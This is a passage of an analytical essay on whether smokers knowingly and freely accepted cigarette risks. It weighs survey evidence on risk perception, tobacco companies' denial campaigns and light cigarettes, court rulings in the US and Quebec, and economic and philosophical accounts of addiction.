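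In *Rational Actors and Rational Fools*, Slovic (2000) argued that people often judge a risk by a quick feeling that something is good or bad, which he called the affect heuristic, and that this misleads young smokers. Viscusi pointed out that young people's feelings about smoking are mostly negative. In Annenberg II, only about 23 percent of those aged 14 to 22 described their first image of smoking as good, compared with about 35 percent of adult smokers. Viscusi's argument is stronger here, at least for smoking in general, but young people who dislike smoking in general may not feel the same way about a cigarette that a friend offers at a party.

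### "It won't happen to me"

The 1985 question was about 100 other people. According to Slovic, studies of many hazards have found that people rate their own risk as lower than that of others in the same position, especially when they think they can control the danger. A smoker might therefore believe that 43 smokers in 100 will get lung cancer but not expect to be one of them.

In Regulation, Viscusi blamed this result on how researchers ask the question. Few drivers admit to being below average, and people asked to compare themselves with the average smoker give similarly flattering answers. When people rate their own risk and other people's separately, he argued, the difference disappears. He also cited a 1993 Gallup poll in which 65 percent of smokers thought smoking had already harmed their health and 78 percent thought they were likely to develop serious health problems if they continued.

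*Smokers' unrealistic optimism about their risk* (Weinstein, Marcus and Moser, 2005) reports a national telephone survey that avoids this objection. It reached 6,369 people, including 1,245 current smokers. Interviewers asked some smokers about their own risk and others about the average smoker's, so nobody had to compare the two. Smokers asked about themselves still gave lower estimates of the risk of lung cancer than those asked about the average smoker. Their estimates barely rose with the number of cigarettes they smoked each day, and more than half of the smokers and former smokers agreed that exercise undoes most of the effects of smoking. Smokers even rated their risk of cancer slightly below their risk of lung cancer, which can't be right because lung cancer is a kind of cancer.

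Earlier results were less consistent. Weinstein and colleagues cite one set of unpublished data in which smokers aged 15 to 19 rated themselves clearly safer than the average smoker but older smokers did not, and another in which neither group did. Such optimism may discourage quitting. *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* cites research in which smokers who underestimated their own chance of cancer were less likely to quit than those who judged it accurately.

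This optimism does not by itself refute Viscusi. A smoker who puts the average risk at 40 in 100 and his own at 25 still places his own risk well above the scientific range. The confusion over cigarettes per day and exercise damages the companies' defense more, because it suggests that many smokers did not know what raised or lowered their own risk.

### Three ways to measure the same risk

The 1985 question has no single correct answer because it did not specify how much the 100 smokers smoked or for how long. In surveys from 2000, 2006 and 2009, Krosnick, Malhotra and colleagues asked more precisely how many of 1,000 people who never smoked would get lung cancer, and how many of 1,000 who smoked a pack a day for 20 years from the age of 20 would (*Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking*, 2017). The health insurer Empire Blue Cross/Blue Shield of New York and the National Science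 Foundation supported the research, according to Stanford News' *Many Americans still underestimate the risks of smoking, Stanford scholars say*.

The two answers yield three measures. Absolute risk is the smoker's chance of getting the disease. Attributable risk is the smoker's chance minus the nonsmoker's, and relative risk is the smoker's chance divided by the nonsmoker's. Krosnick and colleagues used lung cancer death rates of about 3 percent for these smokers and 0.4 percent for nonsmokers as their benchmark.

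Suppose that someone thinks 30 smokers in 100 get lung cancer and 10 nonsmokers in 100 do:

| Measure | This person's belief | Benchmark | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk | 30% | About 3% | Far too high |
| Attributable risk | 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points | About 3 percentage points | Far too high |
| Relative risk | 30 ÷ 10 = 3 times | About 7 times | Too low |

In 2000, nearly all current and former smokers overestimated smokers' absolute risk of lung cancer, and 76 percent overestimated the attributable risk, but 75 percent underestimated the relative risk. The median estimate was that smoking multiplies the risk by 2.5. People underestimated the relative risk largely because they thought lung cancer was common among nonsmokers too. Their median estimate of nonsmokers' risk was 100 in 1,000, compared with a benchmark of about 4 in 1,000. A smoker who believes this can tell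 himself that he might well get lung cancer even if he didn't smoke.

Krosnick and colleagues then tested which measure tracks behavior by comparing smokers with people who had quit. When they set the two measures against each other, people three-quarters of the way up the range of beliefs about relative risk were 14 to 18 percentage points more likely to have quit than people a quarter of the way up, across the three surveys. For attributable risk, the difference was 0.3 to 7 points. They concluded that people may naturally think in ratios, so underestimating relative risk is the error that matters. They acknowledged that the cause may run the other way, since smokers may play down the danger to justify continuing and quitters may play it up.

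Even if people do think in ratios, that doesn't mean they should. The harm a person accepts by smoking is the added chance of disease, and a sevenfold increase in a tiny risk may still be tiny. By that standard, the person in the example overestimates the added risk about sevenfold, and so did not accept more danger than they realized. Krosnick and colleagues show that smokers misunderstand the risk in a way that may keep them smoking, but they do not refute Viscusi's finding that smokers overestimate the added danger of lung cancer.

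### What a smoker would have to know

The knowledge condition requires the customer to understand that the danger is grave, that it applies to him, and that he may not be able to escape it later by stopping. It cannot also require him to know the correct percentages. Hardly anyone knows the chance of dying in a car crash or during surgery, so requiring this would invalidate almost every acceptance of risk.

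From 1985 onward, there is strong evidence that smokers knew smoking was gravely dangerous, because surveys by both sides agree on it. Smokers' knowledge of the details was patchier. *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels*, a randomized trial with Marlboro smokers, found few outright mistakes about their own brand at the start of the trial. Between 13 and 16 percent were unsure about statements on cancer, but about a third were unsure about statements on nicotine and tar.

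It is less clear whether smokers thought the danger applied to them. Most told Gallup that they expected serious health problems if they continued, but in the best-designed test they rated themselves safer than other smokers. The evidence that they did is weakest for the difficulty of quitting. In a 1999 survey that Viscusi cited, more than 90 percent of smokers aged 14 to 22 agreed that quitting is hard for someone who smokes two or more packs a week. Yet a substantial minority of heavy teenage smokers in the Michigan study wrongly expected to have stopped within five years. Misjudging one's own chances of quitting is a serious mistake with an addictive product, because a person who expects to quit at 20 has accepted the risk of only a few years of smoking, rather than forty.

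Survey averages are directly relevant to whether a danger was common knowledge, but they cannot establish assumption of risk, which depends on what the particular plaintiff knew. Even if a survey found that two-thirds of young smokers understood a danger, a given plaintiff might not have.

All of these surveys came too late to measure what people like Rose Cipollone believed when they took up smoking in the 1940s and 1950s. For those years, Viscusi relied partly on press coverage, including twelve articles on the health risks of smoking that Reader's Digest published in the 1950s. These articles show what smokers could have read but are weaker evidence of what they believed, because the cigarette companies were publicly disputing the same research.

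## What did the companies do to affect what customers knew?

On January 4, 1954, American tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. *TIRC Announced*, an archived copy with notes, lists 14 companies and trade associations as sponsors and estimates the audience at 43 million. Newspapers had been reporting experiments that linked tobacco to cancer in mice. The sponsors answered that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not injurious to health. They promised to pay for research into the question.

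Some of the industry's own scientists were already linking smoking to cancer. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist toured the United States and Canada and reported that all but one of the people he met believed smoking causes lung cancer. A 1961 memorandum at Liggett, whose brands Rose Cipollone was still smoking, listed "cancer causing" materials in cigarette tobacco.

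The companies kept to their position in public for more than forty years. The chairman of Philip Morris said on television in 1971 that the company did not accept that cigarettes were hazardous. A vice president of the Tobacco Institute described the strategy in a 1972 memorandum as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". In 1990 R.J. Reynolds wrote to an elementary school principal that scientists did not know what caused the diseases reported to be associated with smoking.

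The early denials are easier to defend than the later ones. Judge Gladys Kessler, who heard the federal government's racketeering case against the companies, found that scientists had not reached a consensus before 1964, and that the companies knew after January 1964 that scientists agreed. But the contents pages of her opinion, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), also record a finding that the companies began a joint campaign of false denial in the 1950s, when they already recognized the link in their internal documents.

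In 1954, about 90 percent of Americans told Gallup they had recently heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 41 percent thought it was a cause. In a 1966 survey, 45 percent of smokers doubted that cigarettes cause lung cancer or said they did not know. More than half of the smokers also agreed that people would not be convinced smoking was harmful until the industry said so. These answers suggest that many smokers were waiting to hear from the companies, but do not show how many people the denials persuaded.

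### "Light" cigarettes

The companies also offered worried smokers cigarettes that seemed safer. Laboratories measured tar and nicotine with a machine that took puffs of a fixed size at fixed intervals. Manufacturers put tiny ventilation holes in the filter, so each puff drew in air along with the smoke and the machine collected less tar.

People do not smoke the way the machine does. A smoker who wants the usual dose of nicotine can take bigger or more frequent puffs, inhale more deeply, cover the ventilation holes with fingers or lips, or smoke more cigarettes. Researchers call this compensation. Suppose ventilation halves the smoke in each machine puff, cutting a cigarette's tar reading from 16 milligrams to 8. A smoker who draws twice as much smoke from it as the machine does still takes in about 16 milligrams.

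A review of industry documents, summarized in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Studies of Tobacco Industry…*, found that the companies knew ventilation would have this effect. Kessler reached the same conclusion. Her 2012 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, restates her findings that the companies concealed what they knew about compensation and made misleading claims about low-tar brands to discourage smokers from quitting.

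Light cigarettes weaken the informed-choice defense even if smokers knew that ordinary cigarettes were deadly. A smoker who thought lights were less harmful, and switched to them instead of quitting, accepted a smaller risk than the one he ran. This argument does not apply to smokers who switched because they preferred the taste.

Philip Morris gradually corrected the impression that light cigarettes were safer, according to a court's *Geanacopoulos v Philip Morris Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2017). It attached leaflets telling smokers not to assume that light brands were less harmful. In 2009 and 2010 it printed "'Lights' does NOT mean safer" on the tear tape of packs that still carried the word "Lights". It dropped the word in mid-2010 and has since sold the same cigarettes under the name Marlboro Gold.

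### The wording of the warnings

The first federal warning was milder than the one regulators had wanted. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, adopted a rule that packs and advertisements must describe smoking as dangerous to health and a possible cause of death from cancer and other diseases. The companies' lawyers and lobbyists pressed Congress for a weaker label that would also block stronger ones. The 1965 act required only the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and only on packs. For several years, it also stopped the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements.

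The companies also resisted a warning about addiction. *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning*, a history based on industry documents, reports that makers of both cigarettes and smokeless tobacco wanted to avoid one. This was probably the warning young smokers most needed, because difficulty in quitting is the danger they seem to have understood least.

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to require graphic warnings. The companies sued under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make businesses carry its messages. One federal appeals court upheld the agency's power in 2012, but another threw out its first set of images that August.

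A company can oppose a more alarming warning without lying if it sincerely believes that everybody already knows the danger. That position was harder to hold in 1965, when the companies themselves said the danger was unproven.

### The racketeering judgment

The Justice Department sued the major cigarette makers in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law against organized crime that also covers patterns of fraud. The trial lasted nine months. Kessler's 2006 opinion ran to more than 4,000 findings of fact, and she later recalled, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2016), that the government had proved its case by "overwhelming evidence". She found that the companies had deceived the public about five things:

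- the diseases that smoking causes
- the addictiveness of nicotine
- the supposed benefits of light and low-tar cigarettes
- their own control of nicotine through cigarette design
- the harm that secondhand smoke does to other people

Kessler found fraud in "most, but not all" of the areas the government had alleged. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Philip Morris said the ruling was "not supported by the law or the evidence presented at trial". But an appeals court upheld the main findings in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

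No smoker received compensation, because in a government suit of this kind a judge can only prevent future violations. Kessler barred terms such as "light" and "mild" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements on the five subjects. In her 2012 text, each statement opened with a line stating that the companies had "deliberately deceived the American public". The companies appealed, and a higher court removed that line because it described past conduct rather than cigarettes.

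The dispute over wording lasted until June 2017. The statements began to appear in newspapers and on television that November, more than eleven years after the judgment. They reached company websites in June 2018 and packs in November 2018, according to the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network. Displays in shops took longer because the appeals court had told Kessler's court to consider the rights of retailers, who had done nothing wrong.

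The parties settled that last issue in 2022. A December order, announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Issues Order Requiring Cigarette Companies to Post Corrective Statements*, required the companies to change their contracts with about 200,000 of the country's roughly 300,000 cigarette retailers so that the shops would display signs with corrective statements. One sign reads, "Smoking kills, on average, 1,200 Americans. Every day." The signs were due by October 1, 2023, and had to stay up until June 30, 2025, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. The statements give the companies better grounds for saying that recent customers knew the danger, but they came decades too late to warn people who took up smoking in the 1950s.

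### Historians as witnesses

The companies hired historians to show what those earlier smokers knew. In 1984 their law firms formed a committee to prepare for a new wave of suits, and it recruited scholars to testify that the public had long known about the danger. The lawyers collected much of the source material themselves. They decided not to call Robert Sobel, who had written a standard history of the cigarette, as a witness because some of his findings conflicted with their case.

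In *Everyone knew but no one had proof* (2006), Robert Proctor, a historian who has testified against the cigarette companies, describes two kinds of testimony historians gave in the companies' defense. Some told juries that people had always known cigarettes were harmful. Historians of medicine testified that doctors still had honest doubts well after the 1950s, which excused the companies' claim that there was no proof. By Proctor's count for the History News Network, about 30 historians had testified for the companies by February 2004, and two, including him, had testified against them. He acknowledged that the industry's historians may sincerely believe they are not misrepresenting anything, and one of them denied under oath that the money had influenced him.

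Critics object mainly to what these witnesses leave out. Most did not consult the companies' internal files because, they said, they were studying what the public could see. That is a fair reason to ignore secret memoranda, but many of the witnesses also ignored cigarette advertising, which the public saw constantly.

A trial in Quebec made it possible to measure the omission. Two historians testified there for three Canadian cigarette companies, relying largely on clippings that students had gathered from four French-language newspapers. The students had instructions not to collect tobacco advertisements, but they copied them anyway, and court rules made the whole collection public. Callard (2015), in *The 'common knowledge' of Quebecers*, sorted 9,765 items published between 1950 and 1989:

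| Type of item | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for tobacco brands | 3,521 | 36% |
| Items mentioning health | 2,830 | 29% |
| Other discouraging items, such as smoking restrictions and fires | 748 | 8% |
| Everything else, including business news and opinion | 2,666 | 27% |

The health items included 144 that denied or questioned the danger and 46 about cigarettes becoming safer. Health stories became a majority of the tobacco items only after 1985. Callard, who works for an antismoking group, classified all the items alone and gave a front-page story the same weight as a small notice. Her count shows roughly equal numbers of items encouraging and discouraging smoking, which fits neither a flood of advertising nor the "deluge of anti-smoking material" that one historian described.

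The Quebec judge, Brian Riordan, gave no weight to the two historians' views on public knowledge. In his view, they had shown how much attention the press paid to smoking. He wrote, "That is not knowledge. That is exposure." He also used their evidence against the companies, reasoning that if ordinary newspaper readers should have known the danger in the 1950s or 1960s, so should the companies, which were then selling cigarettes without a warning.

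Other courts have been more receptive. South Korea's Supreme Court concluded from dozens of press reports that smokers widely recognized the danger, so it found no defect in the warnings. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a commentary on the decision, argues that it is far from clear that people understand the danger at the age when long-term smokers start.

### What alcohol bodies said about cancer

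Researchers have criticized the alcohol industry's public information as well as the tobacco industry's. Mark Petticrew, a public health researcher, and his colleagues studied what 27 organizations connected with the alcohol industry told the public about drinking and cancer. Members of the team describe three tactics in *Reply to Comment on Maani Hessari*. Organizations denied, disputed or left out the evidence that alcohol raises the risk of cancer. Some mentioned cancer but misrepresented the risk, and some steered discussion away from alcohol's independent effect on common cancers.

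The organizations played down breast and colorectal cancer in particular and emphasized rarer types, according to a summary in *Bibliometric Analysis of Corporate Social Responsibility and Its Impact on Community Health*. A drinker who relied on them could learn that alcohol causes some cancers but not that it causes the ones she was most likely to get.

Drinkaware, a British alcohol education charity and one of the 27 organizations studied, disputed the findings. Larsen, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware's website*, argued that the researchers had ignored the rest of the charity's material and how prominently it presented the cancer risk. Petticrew's team stood by the analysis. Even if Drinkaware is right, its objection concerns only one organization. More importantly, the team studied what the organizations published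 and did not test what drinkers believed.

Alcohol companies have also fought cancer labels directly. *News Media and the Influence of the Alcohol Industry* examined press coverage of a labeling study in Yukon, Canada, and a labeling bill in Ireland. The industry's argument that a cancer warning would be inaccurate, misleading or unproven was mentioned 18 times in the Yukon coverage and 25 times in the Irish coverage.

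### Can a firm plead knowledge that it tried to prevent?

It seems perverse to let a company spend decades casting doubt on a danger and then argue that its customers knew all about it. The company's campaign is strong evidence against that argument, because the company presumably paid for it in the belief that some customers could still be reassured. But such a campaign can fail to persuade some customers. A chest surgeon who smoked in 1965, for example, knew the danger regardless of what the Tobacco Institute said.

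One can also object on moral grounds that a company should not benefit from the defense, even against the surgeon, because it tried to deceive him. That may be a good reason to fine the company, but it is a weaker reason to compensate the surgeon, who knew about the risk when he took it.

The companies reply that deception matters only if the particular customer relied on it. Florida now requires smokers who sue for fraudulent concealment to prove that they relied on the deception, and the companies in Quebec argued that nobody could link any individual smoker's harm to their wrongdoing. The companies are right about the surgeon. But most smokers would lack this proof even if the campaign had worked on them, because the more widely a company spreads its message, the harder it is for any one customer to say where she got it. A woman who smoked from 1955 to 1985 might have picked up the industry's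 doubts from a news story that quoted both sides, or from a friend who had read one, without ever seeing a company's statement.

The companies also apply two standards of proof. They use newspaper coverage and national polls to show that a smoker knew the danger, but ask her to identify the specific statement that misled her. If general evidence is enough to show that she knew the danger, it should also be enough to show that she was deceived.

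The reliance rule governs claims of fraud, which the smoker has to prove, and not assumption of risk, a defense the company ordinarily has to prove. A smoker who cannot name an advertisement she believed may lose on fraud, but that does not show she knew the danger. A company that campaigned to create doubt should still be able to argue that she knew, provided it has evidence about her, such as a doctor's advice or what she told her family. General publicity about the danger should not be enough, since the company was working to counteract it.

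In the Quebec case, Riordan found that the companies had conspired from 1962 onward to keep smokers unaware of the hazards, according to the law firm Lavery's bulletin Need to Know (2015). He still held that consumers knew or should have known about the diseases from January 1980, and about addiction from March 1996. Lavery's *Historic Quebec lawsuit against tobacco companies* explains that smokers who started after those dates and continued bore 20 percent of the fault, and the companies 80 percent. The *Cipollone* jury, which rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy, had assigned 80 percent to the smoker and 20 percent to the company.

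Imperial Tobacco Canada (2015) complained that the judgment ignored what adult consumers had known for decades and sought to relieve them of all responsibility. The 20 percent share contradicts the second claim. The Quebec Court of Appeal's *Imperial Tobacco Canada c. Conseil québécois sur le tabac et la santé* (2019) largely upheld the judgment.

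## Does an addicted customer choose freely?

A smoker who knew all the risks can still say that by the time she wanted to stop, she couldn't. Cigarette companies answer that millions of people have stopped. Both statements can be true, so whether the free-choice condition is met depends on how addiction affects a person's ability to choose.

### What addiction does to choice

Many doctors and neuroscientists regard addiction as a brain disease. Brown (2026), in *Cheeseburger Kingpins*, an article on lawsuits against food companies, describes a cycle of three stages. The drug first triggers the brain's reward system. As it wears off, the user goes through withdrawal, with low mood and sometimes physical illness. Craving follows, while stress weakens the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain that restrains impulses. Brown concludes that the urge becomes irresistible, so an addicted person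 could not have done otherwise. The biology supports only the weaker claim that addiction impairs restraint. An addicted person may still have some restraint, and most smokers can sit through a long flight without smoking.

The psychologist Gene Heyman argued in a 2009 book that addiction is a disorder of choice. He thinks addicted people still respond to incentives but give too much weight to the next dose, and that most of them eventually stop. The philosopher Hanna Pickard also considers the evidence for a choice model increasingly strong, but Pickard (2017) proposes holding addicted people responsible without blaming them, an approach drawn from clinical work. Savulescu and Foddy go further in *A Liberal Account of Addiction*. They regard addictive desires as strong ordinary appetites and deny that anyone has shown that addicted people lose self-control.

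Other philosophers locate the problem in a conflict between desires. In a 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who craves a drug but wants not to be moved by the craving. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire that he rejects. Frankfurt held that a willing addict, who is glad to have the craving, is responsible for taking the drug even if he could not have resisted it. Gary Watson compared craving to seduction rather than force, because it works by making the drug seem worth having. R. Jay Wallace called addiction a "defect of the will", meaning that a craving can capture a person's attention and make it harder to act on her own judgment. Brown reads the phrase as blaming addicts, but the difficulty Wallace described may be a reason to blame them less.

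Tadros (2023), in *Craving and Control*, contrasts this kind of account with the view that addicts are excused because they cannot control what they do. The difference matters for the informed-choice defense because, if only inability excuses, a smoker who could have stopped with great effort chose freely. If inner conflict also excuses, a smoker who enjoys the habit and has never wanted to stop may have chosen freely, while one with the same habit who has tried to stop every year for a decade may not have.

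### Rational addiction

The economists Becker and Murphy gave the account most favorable to sellers in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). They argued that even strong addictions usually follow from a consistent plan to get the most satisfaction over a lifetime.

In their model, satisfaction at any moment depends on three quantities: current use of the addictive good (c), consumption of everything else (y), and a stock of past use (S). Leaving aside deliberate efforts to reduce it, the stock changes according to a simple rule:

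change in S = c − δS

Each cigarette adds to the stock, and a fraction δ of the stock wears off each period. For a harmful good, a larger stock lowers overall satisfaction, so a heavy smoker gets less pleasure from the same number of cigarettes than she once did. A larger stock also raises the value of one more cigarette. A smoker can therefore feel worse than she did before she started and still have more reason to smoke now.

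For a rational smoker, the full price of a pack is the shop price plus the money value of the future harm, including lost earnings. She is addicted if smoking more today leads her to smoke more later, which happens when past use raises the value of a cigarette to her by more than it raises the full price. The model also explains why people end strong addictions abruptly. Present and future use reinforce each other so strongly that a modest cut tends to lead to further cuts until the person stops.

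Becker and Murphy cite evidence that smokers consider future harm. By one estimate, cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34 percent 11 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although the diseases smoking causes were decades away for them. Smokers also respond to price. Most studies Becker and Murphy cite imply that a 10 percent price rise reduces cigarette consumption by 4 to 5 percent, and their own model gives a long-run reduction of about 6 percent. These averages include people who never start and light smokers who give up easily, so they do not show how the most addicted smokers behave.

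Critics objected that the theory portrays addicts as happy, when they are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier without the drug. That is a fair answer, but it does not rescue the legal defense, because their idea of rationality is weak, as they acknowledge. It covers a person who gives no weight to the future and, in one of their examples, someone who becomes permanently addicted because of peer pressure as a teenager. A court asking whether a customer chose freely would want to know about that pressure, even if the customer's behavior was consistent with a plan.

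### The smoker who will quit tomorrow

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, accept that smokers look ahead but doubt that they stick to their plans. Using American birth records from 1989 to 1996, which show whether mothers smoked, they found that smoking fell as soon as a state passed a cigarette tax increase, before the tax took effect and while the price was still the same. People who thought only about the present would not have reacted before the price changed. The estimate is fairly imprecise, and it comes from pregnant women, who have an unusual reason to cut down.

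Looking ahead does not mean that a person will later do what she now intends. In experiments, people are far more impatient about a delay that starts today than about the same delay a year from now. Economists call this present bias. Gruber and Köszegi represent it by adding a second discount to the usual one:

value today = U₀ + β(δU₁ + δ²U₂ + …)

U₀ is satisfaction today, and U₁ and U₂ are satisfaction in the next two periods. Here δ is the ordinary discount for each period of waiting, not the rate at which the stock wears off. The extra discount β applies equally to everything after today. A person with a β of 1 has no present bias, while one with a β below 1 gives today extra weight over all later periods.

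Suppose that a smoker has 15,000 days of smoking ahead, about 41 years, and that each day does 1 unit of later harm. Quitting causes 10,000 units of discomfort, all on the day he quits. Let δ be 1, to keep the sums simple, and let β be 0.6, a value economists have used in studies of saving. The table compares him with a smoker who has no present bias:

| Option, as judged today | No present bias (β = 1) | Present bias (β = 0.6) |
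|---|---|---|
| Quit today | −10,000 + 15,000 = 5,000 | −10,000 + 0.6 × 15,000 = −1,000 |
| Quit tomorrow | −10,000 + 14,999 = 4,999 | 0.6 × (−10,000 + 14,999) ≈ 2,999 |
| Never quit | 0 | 0 |

The first smoker quits today. The second decides to quit tomorrow, because he discounts tomorrow's discomfort as much as the later benefits. When tomorrow comes, the discomfort is immediate again, and he puts off quitting for another day. He never chooses to smoke for 14 years, but he keeps postponing for nearly that long, until he has so few days of smoking left that quitting no longer seems worth the discomfort.

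Gruber and Köszegi call a smoker naive if he does not foresee this pattern. A sophisticated smoker does, and may try to bind himself, for instance by betting a friend that he will stop. In one study, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. A smoker with consistent plans would have little reason to punish himself this way.

The data fit both theories, since both predict that smokers respond to future prices, but the theories have very different consequences for policy. Under rational addiction, a cigarette tax should cover only the harm that smokers do to others. Gruber and Köszegi estimate the harm to smokers themselves at about $30 a pack, roughly a hundred times the harm to others, and conclude that even modest present bias justifies a tax at least a dollar higher.

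Present bias alone cannot invalidate a purchase, because it would then also invalidate most decisions to buy dessert or skip the gym. Cigarettes differ because they themselves cause the discomfort that leads smokers to put off quitting.

### How many smokers want to stop, and how many do

In 2022, 67.7 percent of American adults who smoked wanted to quit and 53.3 percent had tried in the past year, but only 8.8 percent had recently succeeded, according to *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024). Success meant having quit within the past year and stayed off cigarettes for at least six months. *Regional and social disparities in cessation behavior and motivation to quit* reports a similar pattern from a 2018–19 national survey, in which 76.6 percent were interested in quitting, 51.9 percent had tried and 7.4 percent had succeeded.

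Viscusi's suggestion that smokers say they want to quit only to deflect criticism does not explain these figures well. About half of them had gone more than a day without a cigarette because they were trying to stop. Gruber and Köszegi cite an estimate that 54 percent of serious attempts to quit fail within a week. They also report that among high school seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 percent of those who had expected to stop were still smoking five years later, compared with 72 percent of those who had expected to continue.

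Yet by 2021, 66.5 percent of American adults who had ever smoked had quit, according to the CDC. That figure somewhat overstates how many smokers quit, because a survey cannot count those who have died. Adult smoking fell from 42 percent in the mid-1960s to 9 percent in 2025, and Fortune (2026) lists taxes, price rises and smoking bans among the causes.

The yearly and lifetime figures are compatible. If 8.8 percent of smokers quit for good each year, about 60 percent would have quit within ten years. A smoker can therefore be very likely to fail to quit this year but likely to succeed eventually. That undermines the reply that anyone who kept smoking must have wanted to. Someone who develops cancer after eight failed attempts to quit did not prefer smoking to quitting in any ordinary sense.

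The chance of quitting successfully also varies with circumstances. In 2022, 16.8 percent of smokers with a graduate degree had recently quit, compared with 4.0 percent of those who had not finished high school, although similar shares of both groups wanted to quit. Fewer than four in ten smokers who tried to quit used medication or counseling. The argument that a plaintiff could have quit is therefore stronger against some plaintiffs than others.

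### Was the first cigarette the free choice?

Defenders of the companies also reply that even if an addicted smoker is not free, she was free when she started, and she knew that smoking could be addictive. Philosophers call this kind of argument tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but we hold him responsible because he chose to drink beforehand.

Burdman, in *Responsibility for addiction*, says that tracing responsibility for addiction back to earlier choices has two requirements. The person must have been responsible for those choices, and addiction must have been a reasonably foreseeable result of them. Almost everyone knows that addiction exists, but Burdman points out that only about 1.7 percent of American adults have a severe substance use disorder, while most have used alcohol or another drug. A careful person might reasonably take a small risk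 for a real benefit, as drivers do. These figures cover all drugs, however, and nicotine may well be more addictive than most. The companies' reply is stronger to the extent that beginners knew this.

Burdman's other argument applies more directly to cigarettes. A beginner may think that addiction happens to other people and that she will quit if smoking becomes a problem. This belief has some basis, since most people with drug problems do eventually stop. But it is hard to imagine wanting to stop and being unable to, and calm people tend to underestimate how strongly a craving will affect them later. Burdman compares them to women who decide before childbirth to go without pain relief and then ask for it once labor begins, even when they have given birth before.

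It is also hard to say which cigarette made a smoker addicted. *Addiction, Responsibility, and a Sorites Problem* describes a father who becomes an alcoholic through a series of drinks, none of which would have made him an alcoholic by itself. Each time, he decided only whether to have a beer that evening. We hold someone who spends a little too much every week responsible for his debt, even though he never decided to go into debt. But he can add up what he has spent, whereas a new smoker cannot reliably tell how close she is to addiction.

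A beginner's choice to smoke therefore counts as accepting the risks of the next thirty years only if she knew the health risks and also knew that addiction was a serious possibility for her and could defeat a sincere decision to stop. An adult who starts today may well meet that standard, because all of this is widely publicized. For older smokers, relying on that first choice works against the companies, because these smokers made it when they were youngest, often too young to buy cigarettes legally, and when the warnings were weakest or did not yet exist.

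The drunk-driver comparison is also limited because the driver's blame does not excuse a bartender who kept serving him. A cigarette company similarly sells the smoker thousands of packs after the first, knowing many customers want to stop.

### Nicotine by design

The argument from free choice is weaker still if the seller deliberately designed the product to be hard to stop using. Such design is called engineered compulsion, and cigarettes are the best-documented example.

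Manufacturers can adjust the dose of nicotine through the blend of tobaccos, the filter and the paper. They can also add ammonia compounds, which make tobacco less acidic and turn more of the nicotine into a "free" form that the body can absorb more quickly. The companies said they used ammonia for flavor and processing, and scientists disagree about how much it changes the dose a smoker receives. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration told Congress that Brown & Williamson had developed a tobacco plant with about twice the usual nicotine and had used it in several American brands.

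Internal documents show that tobacco executives understood why nicotine mattered to their business. Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote in a 1963 memorandum that the company was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". In a 1972 paper on nicotine, Claude Teague, the R.J. Reynolds chemist who had reviewed the cancer research in 1953, compared the tobacco industry to a branch of the pharmaceutical industry.

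On April 14, 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies each testified under oath before a House subcommittee that he believed nicotine was not addictive. The Surgeon General had called smoking an addiction in 1988, but the executives could point to an older definition of addiction that required intoxication, and to an earlier Surgeon General who had called smoking a habit in 1964. The Justice Department investigated them for perjury and brought no charges. The testimony still makes it awkward for the companies to argue that someone who began smoking in 1990 accepted a risk of addiction that their own leaders were denying four years later.

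Controlling the dose is not wrong in itself. Brewers control the strength of beer, and drinkers want them to. But a brewer prints the strength on the label and does not deny that alcohol makes people drunk. Kessler found that the cigarette companies deceived the public about their control of nicotine. Their secrecy left customers less informed, and honest labeling could have corrected that. The design of the cigarettes also reduces customers' freedom to stop, and a label does much less about that.

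A useful test is whether a feature serves people's reasons for using the product or mainly defeats their decision to give it up. Smokers enjoy nicotine's effects, but nicotine also defeats their attempts to quit, so it is hard to say how much of any one person's smoking the design caused. Plaintiffs have since accused makers of gambling machines, processed food and social media of similar designs, and won a verdict in a social media case in 2026.

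### Is becoming addicted an injury?

A smoker who is addicted but otherwise healthy is unlikely to win compensation in the United States. Courts treat addiction as a danger that a seller may have to warn about, but do not count becoming addicted as a harm in itself. According to Brown, this is partly because judges have seen addiction as a failure of will and are reluctant to compensate people for a condition they willingly risked. In 1991 the Supreme Court of Texas rejected a claim against the distiller Seagram for alcohol addiction, ruling that the danger was common knowledge.

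Gregory Keating, a law professor, objected to this rule in a 2021 review for Jotwell. He argued that the law counts a broken finger or a diseased lung as a harm because it impairs a person's normal ability to act, and that addiction also physically impairs this ability by taking away control over what a person consumes. He added that juries blamed smokers for their addictions even though the companies had "chemically disabled their agency".

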